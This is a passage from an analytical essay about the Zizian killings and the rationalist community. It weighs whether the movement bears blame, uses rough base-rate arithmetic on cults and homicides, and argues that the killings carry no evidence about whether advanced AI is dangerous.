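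Salamon puts more weight on how rationalists talk about AI. She told the New York Times that people in the movement expect AI either to bring utopia or to "literally kill everybody". Noor Al-Sibai, in *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders*, quotes her as saying that this is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Salamon, the longtime head of CFAR, has little to gain by saying so. She also thinks LaSota and her friends came hoping to be main characters in the story, found that they would not be, and decided to be main characters anyway. One of Brennan's interviewees made the related point that if every act might affect the fate of the world, an argument about the dishes can feel as important as a gunfight with the police, and the gunfight can stop seeming unusual.

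Yudkowsky, whose writing all the other accounts come back to, sees it differently. He told the same newspaper that early rationalists had thought it important to tolerate weird people, so many weird people joined them, and some turned out to be "genuinely crazy and in a contagious way among the susceptible". On this view, the movement's mistake was letting in the wrong people. CFAR's handling of Dill supports part of this view, since the committee excused a man it should have watched more closely.

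But if the craziness was contagious, it matters what made people susceptible and what they caught, and Yudkowsky's remark covers neither. Blume's story also counts against an explanation based only on who joined. Yudkowsky has an interest in the answer, though Brennan, who blames the promises in Yudkowsky's essays, also says that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building and discourages people from isolating themselves.

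### Whether the movement is to blame

The New Humanist article on the killings holds the rationalist community partly responsible. The rationalists would clearly deserve blame if they had called for violence or sheltered people who committed it, but there is no sign that they did either. LaSota's circle regarded CFAR and MIRI as enemies. The remaining charge is that the movement keeps producing dangerous groups and has not done enough about it.

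To judge whether the rationalist community produces more groups like the Zizians than other communities do, one needs to know how many members it has and how often such groups form elsewhere. Nobody seems to know either number. The killings are a poor guide because their significance depends on the community's size. Suppose 5 people in 100,000 commit a murder each year, which is close to the recent American homicide rate. Over ten years, one would expect 2.5 murderers in a community of 5,000 and 25 in a community of 50,000. Five people from the Zizian circle currently face murder charges, so the community looks more violent than average if it has 5,000 members but less violent if it has 50,000.

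Neither comparison is fair. Educated professionals commit fewer murders than average, which makes five look worse. But all five come from one small circle, so they are closer to a single event than to five separate ones. A critic who starts from that circle because it made the news has also picked the worst case in advance.

Counting high-demand groups works slightly better, since there are more of them. Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen, some of which did no real harm. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user found it unusual for such a small community to have produced several and suspected that something in its way of thinking was responsible. Another replied that rationalism is not that small in the Bay Area, which has had a lot of cults since the 1960s. A third thought the rate must be far above normal, "maybe even by orders of magnitude", but did not give a normal rate. *Some thoughts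 on the cults LW had* originally ended with lessons for the community, but its author deleted them after a reader asked how many users LessWrong had and how often cults form in general.

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". That could be true, but without the missing numbers it is as much a guess as the opposite view. Brennan's account of how particular groups went wrong does not depend on those numbers, because it can be right about Leverage even if groups like it are common everywhere.

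Rationalists and effective altruists disagreed about how much of the criticism to accept. After the January 2025 killings, LessWrong users opened a thread to share information and warn each other about possible danger. One user had gone through acquaintances with friends, looking for anyone who might be drifting towards the Zizians, and had identified only Snyder, who was already under arrest. The user concluded that somebody had made a mistake. Another commenter argued that the community had traumatised LaSota and then disowned her, to which someone replied that hundreds of people had attended the same workshops without coming to harm. Salamon accepted more of the criticism than most. SFist reports that she has acknowledged that rationalist meet-ups were unintentionally an ideal breeding ground for such a group.

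In *Rationalism and EA on the Behind the Bastards podcast*, an effective altruism organiser responded to a four-part series about the Zizians by Robert Evans, the podcast's host. The organiser called the series about as fair as outside coverage was likely to be, partly because Evans had read so much of the original material. Evans had said that rationalism was not a cult but was fertile ground for cults. The organiser proposed that effective altruist events drop "circling" and many similar exercises, because they make strangers feel close very fast and can stir up problems that a therapist should handle.

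### Whether AI is dangerous

The killings are not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Under Bayes' rule, which rationalists like to use for such points, evidence should change someone's mind about a claim only if the chance of seeing it depends on whether the claim is true. LaSota and her friends acted on their beliefs about AI, and they would have read the same blogs and formed the same beliefs whether or not advanced AI turns out to be dangerous. The killings are therefore about equally likely in both cases, and a person who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% before hearing of the Zizians should still put it at 10% afterwards.

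Some people worry about AI mainly because they trust the rationalists' judgement, and they might reasonably trust it less now. That would give them one less reason to worry, but it would not give them a reason to think AI is safe. To judge that, they would have to look at the technical arguments, which do not depend on the character of the people who make them. Salamon's warning about all-or-nothing thinking concerns how such talk affects the people who hear it, so she could be right even if the danger from AI is real.
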